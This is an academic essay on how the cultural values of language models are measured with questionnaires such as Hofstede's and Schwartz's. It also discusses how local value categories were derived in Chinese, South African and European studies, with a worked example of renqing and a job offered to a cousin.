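Luther and Brown compared eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with Hofstede's scores for six countries. For each model and country, they added up the differences on the six dimensions. When the prompt mentioned no country, five of the models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, at 52 points, or about 9 per dimension, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. The two DeepSeek models come from a Chinese company, yet their answers were furthest from China's scores, by more than 40 points per dimension on average.

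They also told the models which country's culture to adopt. Seven of the eight then moved closer to the intended countries overall. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved further away for five of the six countries. When told to answer as French, every model was closer to the United States than to France.

It is reasonable to conclude that the answers depend strongly on the prompt. The claim that most models are American by default is weaker, because comparing average scores directly requires scalar equivalence, which Luther and Brown did not test. This matters because the constant C can change which country a model appears closer to. Hofstede's power distance scores are 40 for the United States and 80 for China. If a model's answers come to 5 before the constant, adding 50 gives 55, which is closer to the United States,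 but adding 65 gives 70, which is closer to China. Luther and Brown used constants that put the midpoint at 50, a convention that does not establish where a model stands relative to real populations.

Some of their other choices also limit the result. They reworded the questions slightly so that every model would answer, and dropped Google's Gemini models because these often gave unrelated replies. On 10 of the 24 questions, average answers differed by less than 1.05 points across all models and countries, so most of the differences between profiles came from one or two questions per dimension.

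Luther and Brown varied the country in the prompt but not the language of the questions. The machine culture study varied the language, and its models gave higher ratings to both kinds of feelings in English. Without a correction, those higher ratings could look like a difference in values.

Studies from 2024 had already found similar instability in models that are now obsolete. Zhong and colleagues gave Hofstede's survey to six models in English and Chinese, having them answer as 54 invented identities that varied in nationality, age and gender. They asked each question ten times for each identity, giving 12,960 answers per model and condition. The identities changed the answers little, and the simulated nations differed much less than real ones do. The language of the questions had a larger effect. But two of the Llama models gave so many unreadable answers in Chinese (about 7% and 24%)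 that the researchers let them reply in English, so the comparison for these two was not purely between languages.

Even the order of the options affected the answers. On an index where a value above 1 means that two sets of answers differ more than those of human nations do, shuffling the options gave values between 0.23 and 0.68 for five models and 1.03 for the sixth. An evaluation that uses a single order could therefore show a cultural difference that is partly caused by that order.

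Questionnaire scores may also fail to predict what a model writes. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a personality questionnaire and had them respond freely to short stories about everyday situations. One model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 out of 5 on its responses to the stories. Other language models scored those responses, so part of the gap may come from the scorers. The study tested personality traits, so it does not show how large the gap would be for values.

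### Why equivalence tests cannot find a missing category

All these problems concern categories that are in the questionnaire. Equivalence tests cannot reveal a missing category, because they use only the answers to the items people were given. Suppose 40 items have the same loadings for Chinese and German respondents, and respondents at the same level of each value give the same average answers, so the questionnaire has scalar equivalence. If repaying favours also guides many of the Chinese respondents when they decide about jobs and loans, but no item mentions favours, the results stay the same. At best, two items that both touch on favours indirectly might correlate more than the factors predict, which would show that something is wrong but not what.

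The journal editorial similarly argues that users of even the best-adapted test still have to ask whether it omits concepts that matter locally, and whether it would look different if someone had developed it in the target culture from the start.

### Coding the cousin's job

A missing category can affect a model's profile. Suppose a young man asks a chatbot whom to hire for a vacancy in his firm, and mentions that his uncle once paid his university fees. The model replies that his cousin, the uncle's son, is out of work, and that hiring him would be a good way to repay the uncle.

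A scorer using Schwartz's ten values would probably choose benevolence, because the reply promotes the welfare of close relatives. Conformity also fits, since "honoring parents and elders" is one of its items. Security is less obvious because Schwartz defines it as the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self, but its items include "reciprocation of favors", so a scorer with the item list might choose it while one with only the definition might not. Tradition is possible if the scorer sees repayment as a family custom. The reply also works against universalism, which includes equality, because other applicants lose their chance. The remaining five values do not apply.

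Now imagine a different reply: hire your cousin, because he needs the money, your uncle expects it and it will keep the family together. It contains no past favour, but it gets the same three main codes:

| Code | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The cousin gets a job | The cousin gets a job |
| Conformity | The nephew honours his uncle | The nephew does what his uncle expects |
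| Security | He returns a favour | The family stays together |
| No code available | He owes a debt to the uncle and can repay it through the son | (nothing missing) |

None of the ten values captures the debt, which is the reason for the first reply. Over thousands of conversations, a model that keeps track of who owes what to whom could therefore have the same profile as one that is merely kind and respectful towards relatives. Many Chinese speakers would see the first reply as a matter of renqing, the norms of reciprocity, favours and affection within relationships, which is also part of the Interpersonal Relatedness factor in Chinese personality data. They might well think the nephew has a duty in the first case and is playing favourites in the second.

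### How far Schwartz's list draws on other cultures

Schwartz started from needs that he thought every society shares, whereas the American psychologist Milton Rokeach had drawn an earlier list of 36 values from the research literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. Schwartz then checked his categories against existing lists, including the Chinese Value Survey of 1987, which researchers built from values that Chinese scholars had named. He concluded that virtually all the items in these lists fit one of his ten types. This shows that an outside observer can sort Chinese values into his categories, as a phonetician can transcribe any language, but not that Chinese people would draw the boundaries in the same places. One reason to doubt that they would is that he put favours under security.

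He also checked whether the list was missing anything. In 19 samples, researchers from ten countries added as many as ten values of their own. For each sample, he drew a map that placed values close together if people rated them similarly. Among Polish teachers, four values about good citizenship formed a separate region, but among Polish students they fell within security. All the other added values fell in the region of a suitable existing type; chastity, for example, fell in tradition. He also looked for large empty areas on the maps, which would suggest that a motive was missing from the list, and found none.

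These checks are better than those most questionnaires receive, though Schwartz says they are not definitive proof. One weakness is that he divided each map into regions that cover the whole surface, so an added value will usually land in one of them. Its position shows which values it resembles, but not whether it predicts something that those values do not. A value could also differ from its neighbours in a way that a two-dimensional map does not show.

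Schwartz's circle of values fitted some samples better than others. For each of 97 samples, he counted how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn the observed order into the predicted one. Fewer than seven swaps was better than chance, and the median was 1.7. Western samples generally fitted better than those from the Far East and South America, but fit also varied within regions. The Japanese samples needed at most one swap, while three from Hebei and Shanghai needed five or six. Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv's *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995) reports that in the average sample about 16% of individual values fell outside their usual type.

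Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided Schwartz's circle of ten values into 19 narrower ones. Most come from splitting the original ten. Security, for example, became personal and societal security, and benevolence became caring and dependability. They also added face, defined as security and power through maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and humility, defined as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things.

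The two additions, face and humility, came from items already in the old survey, not from new fieldwork. Schwartz had counted the items on preserving one's public image as power and those on being humble as tradition. On the maps, the items on face lay closer to security than the other power items did, and humility often separated from tradition. Schwartz and colleagues checked the proposed divisions against maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, so the evidence for them was broad. But they first tested the new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries, none of them in the Far East, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, and they list these regions as a gap.

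The refined list would describe the cousin's job somewhat better. A scorer could distinguish caring for the cousin from being dependable towards the uncle, and add face if the reply mentioned what relatives would think. The list still has no category for reciprocity. Schwartz and colleagues treat the old item, "reciprocating favors/avoiding indebtedness", as a sign of personal security, which they define as safety in one's immediate environment. That fits someone who repays quickly to be free of a debt, but not a nephew who repays his uncle to keep the relationship going.

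### Why start with an imported list at all

The best reason to import a list is that other people have already collected data with it. Schwartz's 1994 analysis alone covered 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. In *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz*, he argued for including values in the European Social Survey because they help to explain attitudes and can reflect social change. The survey has included a short version of his portrait questionnaire since its first round in 2002. A researcher with a new local list has no such data, and if every language community had only its own list, nobody could tell whether a model is more cautious in Igbo than in Korean.

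An imported list also comes with published definitions, so two teams who disagree about a code can check the same wording. Published definitions also make it possible to show that a theory is wrong. Schwartz considered an eleventh type, spirituality, but dropped it because it formed a region of its own in only 42% of samples, even under a relaxed criterion. A list that a researcher writes after reading a model's replies is rarely tested this way.

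Finer imported categories can also reveal relationships that broad ones hide. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not. A single security score would have hidden this difference, and it could similarly hide a difference between a model's advice about neighbours and its advice about borders.

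Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because researchers can add values to a rated list without affecting the ratings of the core ones. A taxonomy builder who imports a list can therefore keep its items unchanged and add local ones, but first has to find out which values people in the community would add.

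## Collecting and grouping value terms within a culture

To find out which values a community would add to an imported list, a researcher has to gather local material and cut it down to a usable length. Psychologists have done this on a large scale in four research efforts. A Chinese project and a South African one collected descriptions of personality, while the Chinese Value Survey and a series of European studies of dictionary words collected values. The material came from very different people, but in every case a few academics decided which terms to merge or drop and what to call the groups.

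### The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory

From the 1970s, psychologists in Chinese societies translated the main Western personality tests and found that some items and scales worked differently there. In the late 1980s, a team from Hong Kong and mainland China began to build its own test, the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory. *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs* (Cheung, Leung and colleagues, 2001) lists the team's sources as contemporary novels, proverbs, the psychological literature on Chinese personality, and informal surveys in which professionals and people in the street described themselves and others. *A Combined Emic-Etic Approach to Personality* (Fan, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) adds the clinical experience of local professionals and results from imported tests in Chinese settings.

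Proverbs, novels and street interviews have different biases. A proverb such as "when you drink water, think of its source" preserves a norm of gratitude, but people repeat the proverb whether or not they follow the norm. A novel gives one writer's view of other people. People stopped in the street mention whatever comes to mind, which is closer to everyday speech but leaves out what seems too obvious to say.

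The team grouped this material into constructs by consensus, so the psychologists themselves set the boundaries between them. Many of the resulting scales have counterparts in Western tests, and one, external versus internal locus of control, takes its name from American psychology. Six scales cover characteristics that the team thought were important in China and missing from imported tests. The table gives each scale's loadings in the team's later factor analysis, which produced four factors, including "Chinese Tradition".

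| Local scale | What it covers | Loading on Chinese Tradition | Other loading of 0.40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renqing | Following norms of reciprocity and exchanging favours and affection | 0.73 | None |
| Harmony | Inner peace, contentment, avoiding conflict | 0.71 | None |
| Modernization | Changing with a modernising society; attitudes to traditional beliefs | −0.57 | None |
| Face | Gaining face and avoiding its loss | 0.55 | Dependability, −0.54 |
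| Thrift | Saving and careful spending, as against spending for pleasure | 0.49 | None |
| Ah-Q mentality | Making excuses for oneself, blaming others and belittling their success | 0.44 | Individualism, 0.45 |

Ah-Q, the hero of a satirical story by Lu Xun from the early 1920s, is a poor labourer who persuades himself that each humiliation is a victory. The Ah-Q category certainly comes from inside Chinese culture, but an educated reformer invented it to criticise his compatriots through a man who could barely hold a pen. Few people would describe themselves in these terms, so the category is emic for Chinese readers but much less clearly so for the people it describes.

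Next, the team wrote statements that people could answer with yes or no. *West Meets East in a New Two-Polarities Model of Personality* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2021) quotes an item from a later version of the renqing scale about whether the respondent would definitely visit a friend or relative in hospital. A value version would have respondents say how much such visits matter to them.

To select items, the team tested them on 1,167 adults in China and 580 in Hong Kong. It dropped items that correlated weakly with the rest of their scale, and items to which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of respondents said yes. It also combined scales that correlated highly with each other and had similar correlations with the other scales.

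The 90% rule makes sense for a test that has to distinguish one person from another, because an item that nearly everyone accepts reveals little about how individuals differ. Near-universal acceptance also limits how strongly an item can correlate with others. If 95% of people say yes to one item and 50% to another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23. But a value that 95% of a community accepts may be its most important one. Someone who borrows this procedure for values should therefore keep such items in a separate list of shared values. They may be especially useful with a language model, since a reply that violates a near-universal norm is more revealing than one that takes a side on an evenly divided question. The Chinese team did keep some extreme items, but only in an "infrequency" scale that detects careless answering.

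The team then gave the revised inventory to people from different regions of China and from Hong Kong. After the team discarded 118 careless or incomplete answer sheets, 2,444 respondents remained, 1,998 from China and 446 from Hong Kong. The samples were meant to be representative, except that respondents needed at least six years of schooling to read the questions. This requirement probably excluded many older and rural people, who might have had the most to say about traditional norms.

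The final inventory had 510 items, with 22 scales for normal personality. Their average alpha was 0.69 in China and 0.70 in Hong Kong, right at the customary minimum. Factor analysis of the 22 scales gave four factors, which together explained 58.9% of the variance:

| Factor | Variance explained | Scales with the highest loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 22.1% | Practical mindedness, responsibility, low emotionality |
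| Chinese Tradition | 15.1% | Renqing, harmony, low flexibility |
| Social Potency | 11.6% | Leadership, low introversion, adventurousness |
| Individualism | 10.1% | Self as against social orientation, logical as against emotional orientation |

The team extracted the factors separately in China and Hong Kong, found an average congruence of 0.88 between them, and then analysed the samples together. A congruence coefficient measures how similar two columns of loadings are, and 1 means they are proportional. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.85 and 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and only higher values indicate that the factors are the same. Pooling the samples was reasonable, but it may have hidden some differences between two societies with very different recent histories.

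All six local scales have an absolute loading of at least 0.40 on Chinese Tradition, which suggests that the factor is coherent. Still, Cheung and colleagues say they chose the name because the factor contains many of the scales they had written to reflect traditional values and norms, so the name partly repeats what they had in mind when they wrote the items. Ah-Q mentality and face are the least clear cases. Ah-Q mentality loads about as strongly on Individualism as on Chinese Tradition, and face loads almost equally on Chinese Tradition and, with the opposite sign, on Dependability. The face scale may be measuring both insecurity about other people's opinions and respect for a social norm. A list of values would need to separate these, since someone can think it right to protect a colleague's face without being anxious about their own.

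The team later renamed the factor Interpersonal Relatedness, after analysing the Chinese scales together with an imported questionnaire.

### The South African Personality Inventory

The Chinese team could rely on a large written literature. When the South African Personality Inventory was developed, South Africa had 11 official languages. Nine were Bantu languages, which about 78% of the population spoke as a first language in 2001. Dictionaries for some of these languages were too limited to be a good source of terms. Bantu languages also tend to have few true adjectives and to use verbs or phrases where English has a word such as "generous". The South African team therefore interviewed people instead.

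Fanny Cheung and her co-authors, in their 2011 comparison of approaches to testing, report that about 120 speakers of each language produced over 50,000 utterances in total, which the project team reduced to 550 groups, then 191, then 37 and finally nine. Valchev, Nel and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and Differences in Implicit Personality Concepts across Ethnocultural Groups*, report 188 groups instead of 191. They analysed 47,598 descriptions from 1,190 people, or about 40 per interview.

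Trained native speakers asked each interviewee to describe ten people, in most cases including a parent, a grandparent, a friend or colleague from another ethnic group, a teacher they liked and a teacher they disliked. People without schooling could describe a villager they liked or disliked instead. One question was how the interviewee would describe the person to somebody who did not know them. Interviewees saw no list of words and could give any number of answers. Asking about a disliked teacher is particularly useful for studying values, since people often name what they care about when they explain what someone did wrong.

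The reduction went through several hands:

1. The interviewers transcribed the recordings and translated them into English, and language experts corrected the translations.
2. The researchers removed purely evaluative words, physical characteristics, facts about a person's life and ambiguous terms.
3. They gave each remaining description a short label. "He loves going out with friends" became "outgoing", for example.
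4. They sorted the labels into 188 facets, each of which combined synonyms and antonyms. "Outgoing" went into Sociable.
5. They grouped the facets into 37 subclusters and nine clusters by their meaning and by which ones tended to occur together. Sociable ended up in Extraversion.

Alewyn Nel, a member of the team, did most of the coding, in frequent discussion with the others. A second person coded a random 200 descriptions and agreed with 86% of his choices, which is good agreement with 188 options, although 200 is less than half a percent of the material. If the remaining 14% is typical, another coder would have put about 6,700 descriptions in a different facet. The team also held workshops with experts on the cultures, who commented on the categories at every level, and asked a separate group of participants to rate how closely the 37 subclusters were related. Their ratings gave a structure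 similar to the nine clusters, but did not reproduce some of the clusters about social relations in detail. Of the four routes, this one gave ordinary members of the communities the most say, including some say over the grouping.

The facets of Integrity, one of the nine clusters, show what can go wrong when a category is an abstract noun. The table gives the percentage of Integrity descriptions that fell into particular facets for each of the study's three population categories. The Black participants spoke Bantu languages, and the others spoke English or Afrikaans.

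| Facet | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| Discriminative | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Fair and discriminative together | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Honest | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| Truthful | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| Honest and truthful together | 26% | 26% | 34% |

Black and White South Africans mention fairness about equally often when complaints about unequal treatment are counted along with the word "fair". Counting only the word makes fairness seem far less important to Black South Africans, because they tend to describe breaches of the principle, while White South Africans tend to name it. In a typical complaint, a Swati speaker said that someone did not buy clothes for everybody. An earlier study by the same project likewise found that Black participants used trait words least and descriptions of behaviour and preferences most.

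The two honesty facets are harder to interpret. The interviewers translated the responses before anyone coded them, so whether a Zulu or Venda phrase became "honest" or "likes telling the truth" depended partly on the translator. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the translators.

A value category needs examples of conduct as well as a name and a definition. If the entry for fairness includes buying clothes for all the children, a person or model coding replies is more likely to recognise fairness in advice that never uses the word. Each entry should also keep its original wording so that a speaker of the language can check the translation later.

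Cluster names can be misleading too. Valchev and colleagues expected Openness to be more prominent among White participants, but it made up 7% of all descriptions from Black participants and 4% of those from White participants. The difference comes largely from the facets grouped under Openness. Religious accounts for 45% of the Openness descriptions from Black participants and Traditional for another 15%, compared with 16% and 3% among White participants. Adventurous, which is closer to what Western psychologists mean by openness, accounts for 10% among White participants and almost none among Black participants. The team placed religion and tradition under a heading borrowed from Western personality research, presumably because someone's attitude to tradition bears on how open they are. Someone who saw only the nine cluster scores would conclude that Black participants emphasized openness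 more, which is nearly the opposite of what people had said.

The project also found a Facilitating cluster, which imported lists represent poorly. It covers being a good guide in life and having a beneficial influence on others, for example by advising or encouraging them. The cluster made up 6% of descriptions from Black participants and 2% from White participants. A category like this might well describe what a chatbot does when it gives advice, so it would be worth testing as a value category.

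The 37 subclusters and nine clusters are based on descriptions that occurred in all 11 languages, so a concept found only in Venda could not become a subcluster. A country needs this restriction for a common test. Of the 188 facets, 150 occurred in at least seven languages and only ten in one or two. Those ten would be the most interesting place to start for anyone building a list for one language.

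### The Chinese Value Survey

For values, the closest precedent is the Chinese Value Survey, published in 1987 by an international team calling itself the Chinese Culture Connection. Its organiser, the Hong Kong psychologist Michael Bond, wanted to see what would happen if researchers reversed the usual practice and gave Westerners a questionnaire based on Chinese concerns. He asked Chinese social scientists to write down at least ten values they considered fundamental for Chinese people. The team removed duplicates, added some items from Chinese philosophy and social science, and arrived at 40 values, including filial piety, thrift, having a sense of shame, and "reciprocation of greetings, favors, and gifts".

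Scholars therefore both named the values and edited the list. One item, "keeping oneself disinterested and pure", sounds more like a classical essay than everyday speech. The survey is emic in that Chinese insiders supplied the categories, but they were a small and highly educated group, and other Chinese people could only rate what was on the list.

University students in 22 countries, including Sweden, Nigeria, Brazil and Taiwan, rated the values. Mainland China joined later. The survey was thus an imposed etic for most of its respondents, with a Chinese list used where researchers usually use an American one.

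The team averaged the ratings in each country and ran the factor analysis on the 22 sets of averages, which gave four factors:

- **Integration** has tolerance and harmony with others at one end and filial piety, among other values, at the opposite end. An entry in the World Database of Happiness, *Study VanHemert et al. (2002a)*, sums it up as a socially stabilising emphasis without family bonding.
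- **Confucian work dynamism** has persistence, thrift, a sense of shame and ordering relationships by status at one end. Reciprocation of favours, respect for tradition, protecting one's face and personal steadiness are at the other.
- **Human-heartedness** covers kindness, patience and courtesy.
- **Moral discipline** covers moderation and having few desires.

Integration, human-heartedness and moral discipline correlated highly with three of the four dimensions that Hofstede had by then derived from a Western survey about work. The team took this as strong evidence that collectivism and compassion are robust dimensions of value. The agreement is impressive because the two lists came from very different people. But some of it may reflect wealth, since richer countries tend to score higher on Hofstede's individualism and lower on power distance.

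Confucian work dynamism correlated with none of Hofstede's dimensions, but it correlated 0.70 with countries' economic growth from 1965 onwards. As Bond had hoped, a list from another culture had revealed a difference between countries that the Western survey had missed. Hofstede adopted Confucian work dynamism as a fifth dimension, long-term orientation, and a later version of it is among the six scores that researchers now calculate for language models with his questionnaire.

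This factor warrants caution because it rests on 22 data points, one per country. The 40 values form 780 pairs, and with 22 countries any correlation stronger than about 0.42 passes the usual 5% test. Even if all the values were unrelated, about 39 pairs would pass. The 0.70 correlation with growth is also imprecise. If it was calculated from all 22 countries, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.87. Several of the East Asian economies that grew fastest in those decades also scored high on the factor, so a few places with much shared history account for a large part of the correlation.

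A factor of country averages also may not describe how values go together in people's minds. In the Chinese personality inventory, renqing, face and thrift all load in the same direction on the Chinese Tradition factor. In the Chinese Value Survey, thrift is at the opposite end from reciprocating favours and protecting one's face. Both results can be correct. Suppose three people in one country rate thrift and reciprocity at 6 and 3, 7 and 4, and 8 and 5, while three people in another country rate them at 3 and 6, 4 and 7, and 5 and 8. Within each country, people who value thrift more also value reciprocity more. But the averages are 7 and 4 in the first country and 4 and 7 in the second, so across countries the two values look like opposites.

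Categories based on how values group within individuals are therefore better for coding what a model says in particular situations. The Chinese Value Survey's 40 items are still useful for building such categories, but its four factors are a poor choice.

Later critics have questioned both the factors and the items. The management scholar Tony Fang objected in 2003 that the values at the two ends of Confucian work dynamism belong together in Chinese thought, so a scale that opposes them makes little sense to Chinese people. *A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) expanded the survey's 40 values to 71. The additions suggest that the survey had gaps, but some may only divide existing values more finely, and one scholar's list cannot show how many of them matter to other people.

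A more direct test came from Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022), who gave the survey in German to 813 people, in English to 404 and in Chinese to 331. Their best version had 29 items and two factors, one of which they named Chinese Traditionalism, and they considered even this version less than optimal. They analysed individuals, not country averages, so the result does not refute the original factors as a description of countries. But researchers would need new evidence before using the four factors to score individuals or a model's replies.

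### Dictionary studies of value words in Europe

The psycho-lexical approach takes value terms from a dictionary rather than from a panel of scholars. It assumes that people are more likely to have words for characteristics that matter more to them (*From Affect to Values*, 2025). Researchers first used it for personality traits and then for values in Estonian, German, Dutch and Spanish.

Researchers first go through a dictionary and mark every word that could name a value, then keep the words they judge relevant enough. A few hundred people rate how far each remaining word is a guiding principle in their own life or in the life of someone they know. Finally, the researchers group the words using factor analysis. The researchers therefore decide what counts as a value word before ordinary speakers rate anything, and they discard most of the candidates at this stage. The Dutch team began with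 several thousand candidates and kept 641.

| Language | Value words rated | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian (2002) | 78 | Not compared here | Six factors |
| German (2003) | 496 | 456 | Five factors |
| Dutch (2008) | 641 | 634 | Eight factors |

The six Estonian factors were benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. All six also loaded on a single broader dimension. This dimension may reflect a general commitment to values or just the tendency to rate everything as important, which Schwartz had warned about. The Estonian factors correlated only moderately with Schwartz's categories, and each was related to several of them. At a higher level, the two systems shared a two-dimensional structure.

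The German factors were intellectualism, harmony, religiosity, materialism and conservatism. Religiosity formed its own group apparently because the source was a dictionary, which contained enough religious words. Schwartz had considered a spirituality type but dropped it because it appeared in too few samples. Concern for others, material or personal advantage, and attachment to tradition appear in both languages under different names and are also among the main ideas in Schwartz's list.

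*German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* compared the German and Dutch data using three procedures and found a recurrent structure of five factors. But the comparison relied on the 168 words that the two lists had in common, 34% of the German words and 26% of the Dutch ones, so a word with no counterpart in the other language could not affect the shared structure. This is how a derived etic should work, but it tells a researcher little about what is particular to Dutch or German. The remaining 473 Dutch and 328 German words would be more useful for that. Many of them probably have near-equivalents that the matching missed, and a bilingual speaker could separate these from the truly local ones.

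Both studies also had fewer participants than words to rate. Large factors can still be stable in such data, but the smaller ones, which are the most likely to be local, depend heavily on who took part.

The Spanish data were part of a three-country comparison that De Raad and colleagues published in 2016. They wanted to cover the values unique to each country and find the structure the countries shared, and they offered their approach as a remedy for problems with Schwartz's theory-driven one. Schwartz's *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* largely dismisses those problems. The evidence on his circle of values is mixed. Values fell in a different order around the circle in the Dutch and Spanish lexical data, but in his usual order in data from an Estonian questionnaire built from dictionary words. Since that questionnaire was not based on his theory, the Estonian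 result is good evidence that the circle is more than a product of his own items. The Dutch and Spanish results suggest that the choice of words still affects the order.

Neither finding settles whether Schwartz's ten categories cover everything a community values. His circle describes how values relate to each other, and a community could arrange its values in his order while also holding two or three he did not list.

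### How terms go missing

Educated compilers affect all four routes, at different points. In the Chinese Value Survey, they supplied the terms. In the dictionary studies, lexicographers had already decided which words to record, favouring standard and written language over dialect, slang and fixed phrases. The South African interviews included people without schooling, but psychologists coded them in English. A researcher can measure the effect by asking two groups with different education for terms and counting those that appear on only one group's list. If market traders keep mentioning a value that no lecturer wrote down, the lecturers' list is incomplete.

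Researchers can also merge synonyms too early. Chinese has *xiàoshùn*, being a dutiful child, and *bào'ēn*, repaying a kindness. An educated compiler could reasonably put both under "family obligation", since parents are the people to whom one owes most. The merged category would then cover both the nephew who hires his cousin because his uncle paid his fees and one who hires him because the uncle expects it. The local list would miss this difference, just as Schwartz's list does. It is safer to keep both terms until people have rated them or sorted examples, because a researcher can merge two categories later but cannot divide one without going back to the original material.

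Merging too few words also distorts the results, because factor analysis gives more weight to topics with many words. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it explains, with each word contributing one unit. If a list contains eight near-synonyms for kindness that correlate at 0.4 with each other, their factor has an eigenvalue of 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8. A single word for repaying favours that correlates with nothing else has an eigenvalue of 1, the usual cutoff for ignoring a factor. The kindness factor then looks nearly four times as important, only because the compiler included more words for it. Writing three or four items for every candidate value, even those with only one word in the language, gives each a fair chance to form a factor.

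Counting how often people mention each term can easily miss important values that matter mainly on rare occasions. Few people describing a friend would mention how she behaved at a funeral, yet mourning properly may be among the strongest duties her community recognises. Counts can also miss values that people consider too obvious to mention and subjects that they avoid with an interviewer.

Asking about violations helps with all of these. A question like "What could someone do here that people would still talk about in ten years?" will probably bring up duties that a request for important values does not. The answers are also concrete, like the complaint about the clothes, so members of the community can more easily check whether the researcher has categorized them correctly.

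## Testing whether a locally derived category is new

Collecting local terms and sorting them into groups doesn't show whether the groups add anything to an imported list. Harmony might be a distinct Chinese concern, or it might be a local name for agreeableness, a trait that Western questionnaires already measure. To find out, researchers give the same people both the local and the imported questionnaire, then check whether the local scales form a factor of their own and whether they predict anything that the imported ones don't.

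The best-known example is the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, which its developers tested against the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality traits. The Big Five are neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), extraversion, openness (imagination, curiosity and an interest in art and feelings), agreeableness and conscientiousness. The inventory measures traits, but the same method would show whether a value such as repaying favours is missing from Schwartz's list.

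### A separate factor and extra prediction

Suppose 300 people complete a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and a new scale about repaying favours. If people who rate security highly nearly always rate repaying favours highly too, a joint factor analysis will put both in the same factor. The new scale then probably adds little.

Forming a separate factor isn't enough to show that a category belongs on a list of basic values, since ten items about football would form one too. The researchers therefore also need an outcome that the new category should help to explain, such as how much money each person has lent to relatives. They predict it by regression, which combines several measures into the best prediction of another. R² is the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for. If Schwartz's ten values give an R² of 0.18 and adding the new scale raises it to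 0.24, the increase of 0.06 is the new scale's incremental validity. Adding a column of random numbers would also raise R², but only by about 0.003 on average in a sample of 300.

### Chinese students

In the first of three studies, Cheung and colleagues gave 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou the 22 personality scales of the Chinese inventory and a Chinese translation of the NEO-PI-R, a standard Big Five questionnaire with six narrower scales, called facets, for each trait. The team analysed all 52 scales together, tried solutions with four to seven factors, and preferred six. The table lists each scale under the factor on which it loaded most strongly, provided that loading was at least 0.40. It omits the second loadings of at least 0.40 that some scales had. Social orientation loaded equally on extraversion and agreeableness and is listed under extraversion.

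| Joint factor | Scales from the Chinese inventory | Facets from the imported questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Inferiority, external locus of control, emotionality, low adventurousness, low leadership | Anxiety, depression, vulnerability, self-consciousness, low interest in ideas |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility, meticulousness, practical mindedness | Self-discipline, deliberation, order and four others |
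| Agreeableness | Graciousness, veraciousness, family orientation | Compliance, straightforwardness, trust, altruism, low hostility |
| Extraversion | Extraversion, social orientation | Gregariousness, warmth, activity, assertiveness, positive emotions |
| Interpersonal Relatedness | Low optimism, renqing, low flexibility, Ah-Q mentality, harmony, face, logical orientation | None |
| Openness | None | Feelings, aesthetics, fantasy, tender-mindedness |

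Much of the Chinese inventory overlaps with the Big Five, although it was developed from Chinese novels, proverbs and street interviews. But one factor, Interpersonal Relatedness (earlier called Chinese Tradition), contained only Chinese scales, and another, Openness, contained only Big Five scales.

Interpersonal Relatedness is not simply the sum of the six scales that the team wrote to capture local concerns. Two of the six, thrift and modernization, had no loading that reached 0.40 on any factor. The strongest loading on Interpersonal Relatedness was −0.63, for optimism, which was not one of the six. The factor's name reasonably describes renqing, harmony and face, but it doesn't explain why pessimists should score high.

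The choice of six factors was also partly a judgement. The sixth factor raised the variance explained only from 46.7% to 50%, and the team preferred the six-factor solution mainly because it made more sense. With five factors, face and Ah-Q mentality joined a mixed group with neuroticism, harmony joined conscientiousness, and renqing did not load above 0.30 on any factor. A scale that loads on none of the imported factors is some evidence that the imported structure is missing something, although a scale with a lot of random error would also load weakly.

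Differences in questionnaire format are probably not the main cause of the two unshared factors. Scales from the same questionnaire may resemble each other because they share a format. The Chinese inventory, for example, uses yes-or-no answers, while the NEO-PI-R uses five degrees of agreement. But if this effect had been strong enough to produce the two factors, the other four would not have mixed scales from both questionnaires so thoroughly.

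A reviewer of the paper made this objection more specific. Agreeing with most of the Interpersonal Relatedness items raises the score, so the factor might only measure a tendency to agree. The negative loading of flexibility does not rule this out, because the published examples of its items describe inflexible people, and agreeing with them lowers the score. Cheung and colleagues replied that other scales with similar wording, such as leadership, should then have loaded on the factor too. But leadership had a secondary loading of 0.40 on it, so this reply is weak. They gave better evidence in a later study, where they reversed half of the items. If people had simply been agreeing, this should have changed the average scores and the correlations among the scales, but neither changed.

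### Managers in Guangzhou and students in Hawaii

The team chose the six factors after looking at the students' answers, so it needed to check them on new people. It tested 372 managers on part-time training courses in Guangzhou and 273 undergraduates in Hawaii. The managers' average age was about 35. Both groups completed the NEO-FFI, a 60-item short form of the Big Five questionnaire, and the four scales that had defined Interpersonal Relatedness most consistently: harmony, renqing, face and flexibility. The Hawaiian students answered in English.

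For the confirmatory factor analysis, the team randomly split the items for each Big Five trait into three groups, which gave 19 measures together with the four Chinese scales. They compared a six-factor model, in which the Chinese scales shared their own factor, with a five-factor model that placed face under neuroticism, flexibility under openness, and harmony and renqing under agreeableness.

| Sample and pattern | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
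|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, six factors | 361.17 | 137 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
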